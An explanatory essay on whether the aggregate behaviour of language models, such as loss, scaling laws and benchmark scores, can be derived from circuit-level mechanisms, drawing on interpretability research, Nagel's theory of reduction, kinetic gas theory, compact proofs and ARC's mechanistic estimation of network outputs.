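# Whether the aggregate behaviour of language models can be derived from circuit-level mechanisms

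## What are the aggregate regularities, and what are features and circuits?

A language model is a neural network that reads text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or a fragment of a word) that might come next. Researchers describe these networks in two ways. The first is statistical. They measure how well a network predicts on average, over millions of tokens or thousands of test questions, and how that average changes as networks grow. The second is mechanistic interpretability. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (Rai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) describes it as reverse-engineering a model's computations into algorithms that a person can understand, starting from small parts and working upwards. The averages are often very regular, and researchers understand some of the parts well. To judge whether anyone can calculate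 the averages from the parts, we first need to know what each description contains.

### Loss and scaling laws

The basic statistical quantity is the loss. For each token of a test text, the penalty is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to that token before seeing it. The penalty is 0.69 for a probability of one half, 4.6 for one in a hundred, and zero for certainty. The loss is the average of these penalties, so lower is better.

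Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained many models of different sizes, from 768 to 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network, leaving out those that encode vocabulary and position), on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens of web text. On logarithmic axes the loss fell along nearly straight lines. A straight line on such axes is a power law, and a fitted formula of this sort is a scaling law. For parameters it reads

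L(N) = (N_c / N)^α

where N is the number of parameters and N_c a constant that depends on the vocabulary and has no deeper meaning. The power α is the scaling exponent, which fixes how fast the loss falls. Kaplan and colleagues fitted one exponent for each resource; the last two columns follow from the exponents by arithmetic.

| Resource | Exponent | Loss after doubling it | Loss after a tenfold increase |
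|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 0.076 | 0.95 of before | 0.84 of before |
| Training data | 0.095 | 0.94 of before | 0.80 of before |
| Training compute | 0.050 | 0.97 of before | 0.89 of before |

Because these exponents are so small, loss falls slowly as resources grow. Halving the loss by adding parameters alone would take about nine thousand times as many parameters. Each law holds only while the other resources are plentiful, and the compute law also assumes that the developer picks the best model size for the available compute.

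Under the 2020 formula, the loss would eventually approach zero, which Kaplan and colleagues knew was impossible because text is never fully predictable. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore includes a floor, L∞, and only the loss above it follows the power law. It also treats the law as a local empirical model because the slope differs between experimental regimes. The exponents in the table are historical values for one data set and one training method.

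Research in 2020 found that, at a given number of parameters, a network's shape hardly affected its loss. A wide network of 6 layers came within 3% of the loss of a much narrower one with 48 layers and a similar parameter count. Anyone who wants to derive the loss from the network's parts has to explain why such different arrangements of them give almost the same value.

### Benchmarks and repeated attempts

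A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers, such as ARC, a collection of multiple-choice science questions. Accuracy is the share of questions the model gets right. It is less sensitive than loss because a small shift in the model's probabilities changes the score only if it changes which answer the model ranks highest.

Models can also sample their answers at random, so they can attempt the same problem several times. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, then at least one of k attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. Averaging this over all the problems gives a curve of success rate against number of attempts. Suppose one model always solves half of a benchmark and never solves the rest, while another has an even chance of solving each problem. Both score 50% with a single attempt. With ten attempts, the first model still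 scores 50% and the second scores 99.9%. The curve therefore depends on how p varies between problems, which the single-attempt score does not show.

Explaining these aggregates mechanistically involves two different tasks. A trained network's loss, its ARC score and its curve of repeated attempts are averages over inputs with the weights held fixed. Those weights determine every output probability, so complete knowledge of the mechanism would in principle be enough to calculate these averages. A scaling law compares separately trained networks. Complete knowledge of one network would give only one point on the curve, and deriving the exponent would also require an account of how mechanisms change with network size.

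### Components, features and superposition

Nearly all the models in question are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, picture the running vector at each position as a shared communication channel, the residual stream. Every component takes its input from the stream and adds its output back in. If r is the stream, a the output of a layer's attention heads and m the output of its MLP block, then layer i computes

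r_i = r_(i−1) + a_i + m_i

After the last layer, the network converts the stream into one score for each token in the vocabulary, called a logit, and then converts the logits into probabilities.

Attention heads move information between positions. Each head computes weights over the earlier tokens and copies a weighted mixture of what the stream holds there to the current position. An MLP (multi-layer perceptron) block works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each entry of the result, and multiplies by a second matrix to get back to the original size. Each intermediate entry is a neuron, and a block typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. The outputs of heads and MLP blocks add up in the stream, but their effects on the final answer don't necessarily add up, because later components apply nonlinear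 functions to the sum.

A feature is a property of the input, such as being about an animal, that the network represents by a direction or pattern in its activations. Features differ from heads, blocks and neurons, which are parts of the architecture. In older work on word vectors, for instance, the vector for "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen", as if gender had its own direction. The term is hard to define precisely. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three definitions and leaned towards defining a feature as a property that any sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron to, though they acknowledged that this is slightly circular.

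In real language models, single neurons seldom match single features, and many respond to several unrelated things. The leading explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions. Elhage, Hume and colleagues trained tiny networks to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were usually all active, the network kept the two most important and dropped the others. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. Features whose directions are not at right angles interfere with each other slightly, but this seldom happens if they rarely occur together. The researchers thought it very unclear how far these results carry over to full-sized networks.

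To separate superposed features, researchers train a second, smaller network called a sparse autoencoder. It converts an activation vector into a much longer list of numbers, almost all of them zero, and then rebuilds the vector as a weighted sum of learned directions, each of which is a candidate feature. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) emphasises that the method needs only activations, not labels. The rebuilt vector never exactly matches the original, and the difference has no interpretation. Partly for that reason, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) returned to analysing individual neurons in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. They found that about 200 neurons in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B accounted almost perfectly for the choice between singular and plural verbs. Researchers have not agreed on whether learned features, neurons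 or something else should be the unit of analysis.

### The Mary and John circuit

A circuit is a subset of components or features, with their connections, that is causally responsible for some behaviour. The best-known example is the circuit in GPT-2 small that completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". GPT-2 small is an OpenAI model from 2019 with 12 layers of 12 attention heads. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) tested the model on more than 100,000 sentences of this kind, generated from 15 templates. The model gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong one in 99.3% of them. The difference averaged 3.56 across all the sentences, and a difference of that size makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one.

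The circuit they identified contains 26 heads. Duplicate-token heads, active at the second "John", mark the name as a repeat. S-inhibition heads (S for subject) move this information to the end of the sentence and reduce the name-mover heads' attention to "John". The name movers then copy the remaining name into the output. Some other heads have stranger roles. Two push against the correct answer. Induction heads, known for continuing repeated sequences, help to signal the repetition. Backup name movers contribute little until the regular ones stop working.

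### How researchers find a circuit

Researchers find a circuit by interfering with the network. Ablation means switching off a component and measuring how much worse the network performs. The crudest way is to set the component's output to zero, but later components may rely on its usual output. Wang and colleagues instead replace the output with its average over similar sentences with three unrelated names. The average preserves the information that a name appears in that position, but not which name it is.

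Activation patching is more targeted. The researcher runs the model on one prompt and saves its activations, then runs it on a second prompt that differs in one chosen way, replacing one component's activation with the saved value. The change in the output measures what that component contributes to the difference between the prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda distinguish two directions in *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024). Noising inserts activations from a corrupted prompt (such as the one with three unrelated names) into a run on the clean prompt. If the right answer disappears, the component was necessary. Denoising inserts clean activations into a run on the corrupted prompt, and if the right answer comes back, the component was sufficient.

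Noising and denoising can each miss heads that matter. Noising one of two heads changes nothing if either can produce the answer, and denoising one changes nothing if the answer needs both. When Wang and colleagues disabled all the name movers at once, the logit difference dropped by only 5% because backup heads had taken over. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) calculates how much patching misses in an idealised setting, where cubic polynomials describe how several sites jointly affect the output. With linear connections, patching one site at a time misses 30% of the dimensions of the space of these polynomials for two sites, and 71.4% for five.

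Patching also requires a separate run for each component, which takes a lot of compute when a model has hundreds of thousands of neurons. Attribution patching estimates all the effects together by multiplying each component's change in activation by the gradient, the rate at which the output changes with that activation. The estimate assumes a straight-line response and can be poor. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) reports only a weak correlation between estimated and true patching effects (an R² of 0.27). Newer variants correct the gradient in different ways and can produce different circuits. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) applied two of them to the same tasks, and only about 23% of the heads and MLP blocks that appeared in either circuit appeared in both.

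### How they judge it

To test a whole circuit, researchers ablate everything outside it and compare what is left with the full model. This is a test of faithfulness, and a common score is

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

where m is the average of some measure, such as the logit difference, for the circuit C, the full model M and the model with everything ablated, ∅. A perfect circuit scores 1. Definitions vary, though. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) compares the full probability distributions of circuit and model, so a faithfulness figure means little without its formula.

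Wang and colleagues compared logit differences, and their circuit reached 87% of the model's. They also removed the same heads from the circuit and the model to test whether the two still behaved alike. They did for most choices of heads, but a deliberate search for bad cases found sets whose removal made the two logit differences differ by 3.09, nearly as much as the model's original logit difference of 3.56. A circuit can therefore be sufficient for a behaviour and still leave out much of what the model can use to produce it.

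A faithfulness score is an average, so it can hide cases where the circuit and the model disagree. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) re-evaluated the Mary and John circuit and gave it a score of 0.956. The circuit gave the model's answer on 99.5% of the sentences that the model gets right, but on only 15.2% of those the model gets wrong. In one of their test sets, GPT-2 small failed on 225 of 26,000 sentences, a little under 0.9%. At those rates, the circuit would fail on roughly 0.6% of sentences. This is close to the model's own rate, but most of the failures would be on different sentences. Matching the model's aggregate behaviour is therefore weak evidence that the circuit contains the mechanism behind that behaviour.

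### From chosen prompts to everything the model does

Heimersheim and Nanda warn that patching results hold only for the distribution of prompts in the experiment. The Mary and John circuit, for example, concerns the prediction of one token at the end of prompts built from 15 templates. *Circuit Tracing*, which replaces a model's MLP blocks with a more interpretable stand-in and graphs the computation, also works on chosen prompts. Kaplan and colleagues, by contrast, measured loss on 660 million tokens of held-out web text, and the loss on any of those tokens can depend on grammar, facts, names, style or arithmetic.

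Even on this task, the circuit accounts for only part of the loss. The logit difference compares two names, whereas the loss depends on the probability of "Mary" among some 50,000 tokens. That probability averages 49%, and the logit difference does not measure how the model divides most of the remainder. The circuit also does not carry over unchanged to a larger model. In a preliminary look at GPT-2 medium, Wang and colleagues again found that a few heads drive the output directly, but not all of them attended to the two names. Yet Kaplan and colleagues' curve runs smoothly through models of both sizes.

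Researchers isolate mechanisms one narrow behaviour at a time, and the mechanisms may differ from one network to the next. The puzzle is how these mechanisms could add up to an average over everything the model does, and why that average follows such a simple curve.

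## What would count as deriving an aggregate from mechanisms?

In one sense, anyone with a network's weights can derive its benchmark score by running the network on each item and adding up the results, but this explains nothing. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that researchers know a network's weights exactly and can compute its output for any input, yet still don't understand it. They link understanding to compression and say that an explanation should be more concise than the observations it covers, and that a person should be able to use it to reproduce those observations or predict new ones. Running a network on a thousand questions doesn't let a person predict its result on the next one.

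A derivation therefore has to use a description of the mechanisms to calculate the average in fewer steps. In the classic example from physics, the pressure of a gas follows from the motion of its molecules.

### Nagel's account of reduction

Ernest Nagel, in *The Structure of Science* (1961), used the gas case to work out what such derivations require. On his account, one science reduces to another when its laws follow logically from the other's theory. The gas law relates pressure and volume to temperature, but the word "temperature" does not occur in the theory of moving particles, and a valid deduction can't normally end in a term that its premises lack. The deduction therefore needs an extra premise, called a bridge principle, that connects the two vocabularies. Nagel's two formal conditions are that bridge principles must link every missing term to the lower-level theory (connectability)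 and that the higher-level laws must then follow (derivability).

For gases, the bridge principle is that temperature is proportional to the average kinetic energy of the molecules. Nagel denies that the meanings of the words make this true, since people measured temperature long before they knew of molecules. The principle can serve as a convention, or as a factual claim if physicists can work out the molecular energy from other measurements. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Kinetic Theory of Gases* warns against defining temperature as mean kinetic energy, because the proportionality fails at low temperatures and in dense gases.

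Philosophers disagree about whether Nagel asked for too much. *Confusions over Reduction and Emergence* objects that scientists can rarely deduce higher-level results exactly. *Who's Afraid of Nagelian Reduction?* (Dizadji-Bahmani, Frigg and Hartmann, 2010) argues that none of the usual objections refutes his account. For language models, an approximate deduction is good enough if it comes with an estimate of its error, and it would be unreasonable to demand an exact one.

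### From molecules to pressure

The textbook unit *Kinetic Theory* gives the derivation in full. A molecule of mass m flies at a wall with speed v_x at right angles to it and bounces straight back, so it transfers momentum 2mv_x to the wall. In a short time Δt, only molecules within a distance v_xΔt of the wall can reach it, and half of those are moving the wrong way. If the container has volume V and holds N_i molecules with this speed, the number that strike an area A is

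½ · (N_i / V) · A · v_x · Δt

Multiplying by 2mv_x gives the total momentum transferred. Dividing by Δt gives the force, and dividing by A gives the pressure from these molecules, N_i m v_x² / V. The next step is to sum over all speeds. Because the molecules favour no direction, the average of v_x² is one third of the average squared speed, and the result is

PV = (2/3) N E

where P is the pressure, N the number of molecules and E their average kinetic energy. The bridge principle E = (3/2)kT, with k a constant and T the temperature, turns this into the gas law, PV = NkT.

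Besides the bridge, this derivation uses three kinds of premise. The first is the mechanics of a single molecule hitting a wall. The second is statistical. Nagel's version assumes that a molecule is equally likely to occupy any small range of positions and velocities that the total energy allows, and that its chances do not depend on where the other molecules are. The third is that there are very many molecules, typically around 10²⁴.

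A gauge shows a steady pressure because the molecules are numerous and move independently. When contributions are independent, their total fluctuates by roughly one part in the square root of their number, which for 10²⁴ molecules is one part in a trillion. If the molecules moved in step, the average force on the wall would be the same, but the pressure would fluctuate widely.

Physicists add independence as an assumption, because it does not follow from Newton's laws. For a long time they could not prove that it survives collisions, which make the molecules' motions depend on one another. Deng, Hani and Ma (2025), in *Hilbert's sixth problem*, proved that it approximately does for a dilute gas of hard spheres. They still assume that the spheres start out independent, except that no two can overlap, and then let the number of spheres grow while their diameter shrinks. The joint distribution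 of any small group of spheres stays close to what independence would give, with an error no larger than a fixed power of the diameter. A 1975 proof worked only for short times. The new one holds for as long as Boltzmann's equation, which describes the density of a single particle, has a well-behaved solution. Deng and colleagues then derive the equations of fluid flow from Boltzmann's equation.

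### The same premises for a language model

In a language model, the bridge is the easier part. Loss is by definition a function of the network's output probabilities, so it doesn't raise the problem that temperature does. Benchmark accuracy also needs a scoring rule, and it depends on the prompt and on how the software picks an answer from the probabilities. Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore treat most capability tests as tests of a whole system, of which the network is one part.

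The other premises are harder to supply. A derivation needs an account of the mechanisms: what each one does and on which inputs it succeeds. It needs the frequency with which inputs call on each mechanism, alone and together with others. And it needs a composition rule, a statement of how the effects of several mechanisms combine on one input. For accuracy, the pieces fit together as

accuracy = Σ f(S) · g(S)

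The sum runs over every possible set S of mechanisms. Here f(S) is the share of items on which exactly the mechanisms in S succeed, and g(S), the composition rule, is the chance of a correct answer on those items. For gases, the composition rule follows from the fact that momentum adds up, but the effects of a transformer's components on its answer do not necessarily add up.

Suppose mechanism A solves 60% of the items on a benchmark, mechanism B solves 50%, and the network answers an item correctly if either mechanism solves it. These figures do not determine the network's accuracy, because both mechanisms may solve some of the same items, and adding the percentages counts those items twice. The overlap must be at least 10% of the items, or the total would exceed 100%, and it can't be more than the 50% that B solves. The table also shows the case where the network needs both mechanisms to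 answer correctly.

| Items that both A and B solve | Accuracy if either is enough | Accuracy if both are needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (smallest possible overlap) | 100% | 10% |
| 30% (A and B independent) | 80% | 30% |
| 50% (largest possible overlap) | 60% | 50% |

Therefore, even if we know the composition rule and exactly how often each mechanism works, the accuracy could be anywhere from 60% to 100%. Without the rule, it could be as low as 10%.

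Suppose mechanism A solves 60% of a benchmark's questions, mechanism B solves 50%, and the network answers correctly whenever at least one of them does. If we assume the mechanisms are independent, as for gases, the predicted accuracy is 80%. But questions differ in difficulty, and a question that is easy for one mechanism is often easy for the other. Say half the questions are easy and half are hard. A solves 90% of the easy ones and 30% of the hard ones, and B solves 80% and 20%. The overall rates are still 60% and 50%. Even if A and B are independent within each half, the network gets 98% of the easy questions and 44% of the hard ones, for an accuracy of 71%. With a larger benchmark, the measured score would settle more firmly at 71%, so the estimate of 80% would still be wrong.

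The example also shows why circuits alone are not enough. If nine tenths of the benchmark's items were easy, the same network with the same two mechanisms would score 93%. Training leaves traces of the training text in the weights, but the weights don't determine which questions a benchmark contains, so every derivation of an average also has to include the frequencies of inputs in the data. Ayonrinde and Jaburi likewise define a faithful explanation as one that matches a network's internal steps over a stated distribution of inputs.

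Such derivations can still count as reductions. Nagel regards thermodynamics as reducible to a mechanics that includes statistical assumptions about molecules, but not to the mechanics of 1700, which had none. Whether a premise about frequencies is legitimate depends on how the researcher obtains them. Counting the easy and hard items in a benchmark is legitimate, and so is estimating the overlap from a sample. Running the network on every item to find out which mechanisms succeed just repeats the trivial calculation.

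### Four grades of success

Attempts at derivation can succeed to different degrees. The least demanding result is an explanation of a known score. If the model scored 71%, a researcher who knows the success rates of A and B can attribute the score to an overlap of 39%. The same arithmetic would fit any score from 60% to 100%, so the explanation becomes evidence only if the researcher measures the overlap separately. Nagel makes a similar point about gases. If the gas law were the only thing that followed from the theory, the bridge principle for temperature would be an ad hoc assumption, supported only by the law it was meant to explain.

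A harder test is to predict a held-out aggregate, an average that was not used to build the account. Kinetic theory passed a test of this kind. If all the energy of a gas lies in the movement of its molecules from place to place, warming one mole by one degree at constant volume should take 2.98 calories. *Kinetic Theory* gives measured values of 2.98 for both argon and helium. Nitrogen needs 4.93 and carbon dioxide 6.75, because their molecules also take up energy in other ways, such as by rotating. These failed predictions showed that the list of mechanisms was incomplete. The equivalent test for the example above would be to measure how A and B do on easy and hard items in one benchmark, count the easy and hard items in another, and predict the 93% before anyone runs the model on it.

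A proof gives a guaranteed range. For example, the interval from 60% to 100% follows from the two success rates and the composition rule, whatever the overlap. For a real network, the success rates would themselves have to be proved from the weights. A guaranteed range may still be too wide to be useful. Accuracy always lies between 0% and 100%, and establishing that requires no interpretability research. A proved bound is therefore not always more useful than a good prediction.

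The most ambitious goal is to predict the behaviour of a model that nobody has trained yet. With no weights to inspect, a researcher has to know which mechanisms training will produce, how reliable they will be and how they will overlap. The physics of gases offers little guidance, because a larger tank of helium contains the same kind of molecules as a small one, whereas a larger model may contain different mechanisms. Small errors also grow as predictions extend to larger models. A derivation that gave a parameter exponent of 0.086, instead of the 0.076 that Kaplan and colleagues fitted, would put the loss about 2% too low after a tenfold increase in parameters and about 7% too low after a thousandfold increase.

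A fitted scaling law can forecast a larger model's loss without using any information about mechanisms. A forecast counts as a derivation only if it depends at least partly on assumptions about the mechanisms. One way to check is to change those assumptions and see whether the forecast changes.

### In principle and in practice

Nagel wrote in 1961 that only "stupendous mathematical difficulties" seemed to prevent physicists from deriving much more of chemistry from quantum theory. The theory was adequate, but nobody could do the calculations. For a trained network and a fixed benchmark, the calculation is possible in principle, and it is easy in practice in its trivial form, since one can simply run the network on every item and average the results. Nobody can compute an average over all possible text this way, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives about 10⁴⁷ sequences of just ten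 tokens. Knowing the mechanisms does not automatically shorten the calculation, because twenty mechanisms can succeed or fail in over a million combinations, each with its own frequency. Physicists avoid this problem because the molecules they study are alike and nearly independent, so one distribution describes them all. Interpretability researchers need a comparable simplification.

Other arguments would apply even with unlimited computing power. Some philosophers hold, for example, that a law is independent of its mechanisms if many different ones could produce it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi take a milder view, warning that it may be difficult or even impossible to turn low-level explanations into higher-level ones, but describing this as a limit researchers may be able to overcome.

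In *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, Kästner and Crook recommend taking a network apart into functional components and putting it back together, and they are optimistic that this will let researchers anticipate its behaviour on untested inputs. Their main example is the image classifier InceptionV1, in which Chris Olah and colleagues identified a circuit of about 50,000 parameters that detects curves. A member of the team then built a curve detector with the same structure, setting the weights by hand, and it responded to test images much as the original did. This is strong evidence that the team understood the mechanism. To derive the classifier's accuracy on photographs, they would also need to know how often the right answer depends on detecting a curve and what the later layers do with the circuit's output.

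## Can a network's average output be calculated from its weights?

Two research programmes have tried to calculate a network's average output from its weights with less work than running it on every input. One proves a lower bound on the network's accuracy. The other tries to estimate the average, without a guarantee, more accurately than random sampling can with the same amount of computing. Both have succeeded only on networks far simpler than a language model, but they are the most literal attempts at a derivation so far.

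### Proving a lower bound on accuracy

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained 151 small transformers, each from a different random seed, to find the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. Each transformer has one layer, with one attention head and no MLP block. There are only 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs, so the transformers can be run on all of them and the proofs compared with their actual accuracy, which averages 99.92%.

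The researchers first analysed one network by hand. Its head gives each number a score that rises by about 1.24 for each increase of 1 in the number. Attention weights are exponential in the scores, so a number gets roughly 3.4 times as much weight as a number one smaller. The head then copies whatever it attends to into the output. On the input 50, 49, 49, 49, such a head would put about 53% of its attention on the 50 and divide the rest among the three 49s. The order of the numbers and the direct path around the head hardly matter. Measurements on all 151 networks confirmed the same mechanism.

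Each proof consists of a program that computes a number from the weights and a mathematical argument that this number never exceeds the true accuracy, whatever the weights are. The researchers use their interpretation of the network only to design the program, so a mistaken interpretation can make the bound too low to be useful but can't make it false. The length of a proof is roughly the number of arithmetic operations the program performs.

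The longest proof runs the network on every input and gets the exact accuracy. A much shorter one relies on the fact that the head outputs a weighted average. If the network is right on 50, 3, 3, 7 and on 50, 20, 20, 7, and on a few similar sequences, then it must also be right on 50, 3, 20, 7. The shorter proof therefore needs to check only sequences with at most three different numbers. The computation it requires grows with the cube of the vocabulary size, compared with the fifth power for the exhaustive proof. It counts a sequence as wrong if the network gets any of the corresponding simpler sequences wrong, so its bound is below the true accuracy.

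If the program is to use less than cubic computation, it can't check every combination of three numbers, so it has to treat whole groups of cases as if they were all as bad as the worst one. Suppose two parts of the network affect the answer and both depend on the largest number in the input. Taking the worst case of each part separately gives a valid bound, but it may be looser than necessary, because the two worst cases may belong to different inputs and never occur together. Gross and colleagues tighten the bound by moving the average effect of one part into the calculation for the other. The table gives the bounds for five of their 102 strategies, averaged over the 151 networks.

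| Proof strategy | Operations (approximate) | Proved accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 141 trillion | 99.9% |
| Cubic | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic, with the averaging step | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic, without it | 2 million | 34.9% |
| Sub-cubic, with a crude approximation of the direct path | 2 million | 0.0003% |

The cubic proof needs about four million times fewer operations than the exhaustive one and loses less than five percentage points. Reducing the number of operations by another factor of 16 loses a further 25 points, even when the program uses everything the researchers know about the mechanism.

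Understanding seems to make proofs shorter. Gross and colleagues counted how many free numbers are still needed to describe a network's behaviour, given the structure that a proof assumes. The exhaustive proof leaves about a billion, the cubic one about 16,000 and the sub-cubic ones 4,000 to 8,000. The researchers could not shorten the check of the copying step, apparently because they did not understand how the weights carry it out. The accuracy of the understanding also matters. Some of the short proofs treat the head's scores as depending only on the size of the number attended to, and these gave tighter bounds for networks where that was closer to true. Still, the researchers learned nothing fundamentally new about the networks from the proofs.

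*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) treats compact proofs as a general test for mechanistic explanations. It turns an explanation into a program, then judges the explanation by how tight the bound is and how little compute the program needs. This is stricter than the usual faithfulness score, which sets the unexplained parts to zeros or averages, because a proof must hold even when those parts take the most damaging values possible.

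### Structureless error

This worst-case assumption is the main obstacle to larger proofs. The table of attention scores in these networks is a product of several matrices. A single pattern describes it almost perfectly, since its strongest component is about 620 times as large as the next, but computing the product takes many operations. A program could use fewer operations by approximating each matrix separately and then combining the approximations. Each approximation leaves a small remainder with no known structure. The remainders almost cancel in the real network, but a proof can't rely on this without justification. When Gross and colleagues allowed for the worst possible combination of remainders, the possible error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, which made the bound useless.

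A hundred independent errors, each equally likely to be +1 or −1, typically add up to about 10 in size because most of them cancel. A proof that uses only the size of each error has to allow for a total of 100. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short, intelligible explanation for why small errors don't build up across a network's layers. If so, proofs for deep networks will be either very long or very weak, however well researchers understand the main mechanism. Gross and colleagues suggest replacing worst-case guarantees with estimates of what typically happens.

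### Competing with random sampling

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), an AI safety organisation that helped to fund the work on compact proofs, has taken this second route. It wants to estimate how often a network would do something catastrophic, even if the event is too rare to turn up in tests. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives a simple example. Suppose an output is catastrophic only if three conditions hold at once, and each holds for one input in a million. If the conditions are independent, all three hold with probability 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating this probability by running the network on random inputs would take around 10¹⁸ runs. Someone who knows the three conditions and that they are independent can estimate each probability separately, with about three million runs in all, and multiply the results.

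As with two mechanisms on a benchmark, the separate rates don't determine the combined rate. If the three conditions always held together, the probability would be one in a million, a trillion times higher than if they were independent.

ARC calls an estimate "mechanistic" if it follows from the structure of the network and does not assume that untested inputs resemble tested ones. The term has no formal definition. Suppose a network outputs either 0 or 1, and a rough analysis gives no reason to expect an average other than 0. The network is then run on a hundred of its 2ⁿ possible inputs and outputs 1 every time. Estimating the average by sampling would give 1. A mechanistic estimate would have to be 100/2ⁿ, because it can't treat those hundred results as evidence about the other inputs. Justifying an estimate of 1 would require an explanation of why the network always outputs 1. A mechanistic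 estimator may choose at random which inputs to examine, as long as it doesn't generalise from them.

This restriction seems to throw away a very effective tool, but ARC conjectures that it costs nothing, provided the estimator gets a suitable explanation of the network. This is the matching sampling principle. In outline, every network has an explanation, no longer than a fixed multiple of its number of parameters, from which an estimator can calculate the average output at least as accurately as sampling could with the same compute. Stated this way, the principle has a loophole, because the explanation could simply contain the answer. ARC therefore requires one explanation to serve for many questions c, chosen at random after the explanation is fixed:

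average over c of (G_c − μ_c)² ≤ ε² × average over c of σ_c²

Here G_c is the estimate, μ_c is the true average output for question c, and σ_c² is the variance of the output across inputs. The right-hand side is the error of an average over 1/ε² random samples. The estimator may use about as much computing time as that sampling would take.

ARC's argument for the principle is that large deviations from a simple estimate have causes. Suppose a circuit of logic gates with 100 input bits should output 1 on 50% of inputs by a simple estimate, but the true figure is 49%. About 10,000 samples would reveal the difference. If it arises because several gates share inputs, an explanation can include that fact. If only the first ten bits matter and the output just happens to be 1 for 49% of their 1,024 combinations, the explanation can identify those bits, and the estimator can check every combination.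 These examples make the principle plausible but are far from a proof. Surprisingly, the principle also implies that someone could work out how often one chess-playing network beats another from the rules and the networks' strategies, without having them play.

ARC wants explanations that an algorithm can use, whether or not people can understand them. It expects them to be written in a formal language, and possibly to be as long and incomprehensible as the network. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, by contrast, want explanations that a person can use. If ARC succeeded completely, the network's average output could be derived from its structure, but people might still not understand why it has that value.

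### Cumulant propagation

ARC's clearest success came in May 2026 with *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026), which studies untrained MLPs, whose weights are random numbers. The task is to estimate the average output of a network with one particular set of weights over random inputs, where each entry of an input follows a standard Gaussian distribution (a bell curve).

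For a network with one hidden layer, a person can calculate the average output exactly from the weights, without running the network on any input. For example, a network might have two independent inputs, x and y, each Gaussian with mean zero and standard deviation 1, and two hidden neurons. The first neuron receives 3x + 4y, which is Gaussian with mean zero and standard deviation √(3² + 4²) = 5. The activation function, ReLU, replaces negative values with zero. After ReLU, a Gaussian that had mean zero has a mean equal to its original standard deviation divided by √(2π), so the first neuron's mean is 5/√(2π), or about 1.99. The second neuron receives only y, so its mean is 1/√(2π), or about 0.40. If the output is the first neuron minus twice the second, the average output is (5 − 2)/√(2π), or about 1.20.

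A second hidden layer makes this harder. Its neurons receive sums of values that have passed through ReLU and are neither Gaussian nor independent. In a wide network, each sum has many terms and is close to Gaussian, but the small deviations affect the answer. These deviations can be tracked with cumulants. First-order cumulants are the neurons' means, and second-order cumulants are their variances and covariances. Higher-order cumulants describe skewness and more complicated joint patterns, and are all zero for a Gaussian.

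Wu and colleagues choose a maximum order K and carry the cumulants up to that order through the network:

1. At the input, every mean is 0, every variance is 1, and all other cumulants are 0.
2. When the network multiplies by a weight matrix W, the new means are W times the old ones, and the new covariance matrix is W times the old one times W transposed. Cumulants of order k need k copies of W. If the incoming cumulants are right, this step is exact.
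3. At the activation function, the algorithm replaces ReLU with a series of polynomials suited to Gaussian variables (Hermite polynomials). A formula then gives the new cumulants as a sum over combinations of the old ones. The algorithm keeps only the larger terms, which makes this step approximate.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 for each layer. At the output, the first-order cumulants are the estimated means.

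Dropping terms in step 3 is safe only for some of the cumulants. The covariance between two different neurons is typically about 1/√n, where n is the width, so terms containing high powers of it soon become negligible. But a neuron's own variance doesn't shrink as the network gets wider. Wu and colleagues therefore use a different method for terms in which a neuron appears more than once, and for odd K they also track one summary number from the next order up. When they left out these two corrections, the error stopped falling with width.

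They proved that their best algorithm reaches an error of the same order as sampling with fewer operations, by a factor of the network's width, n. In these networks, averaging 1/ε² samples gives a squared error of about ε². Each run takes on the order of n² operations, so sampling takes about n²/ε² in total, while their algorithm takes about n/ε². The theorem assumes a fixed number of layers and polynomial activation functions, and it holds only when the target squared error is at most of order 1/n². It also describes the average over random weights, so it doesn't guarantee an accurate estimate for any single network. For larger errors, they proved only that a basic version of the algorithm matches sampling up to a constant factor.

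The experiments used ReLU networks. With four hidden layers of width 256, the algorithms beat sampling at computing budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude, sometimes by a factor of more than 100. With two hidden layers, that factor reached about 1,000. With eight, the fourth-order version did worse than sampling. These comparisons count arithmetic operations. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports that the algorithms often take longer to run than sampling, because the researchers did not optimise them for hardware.

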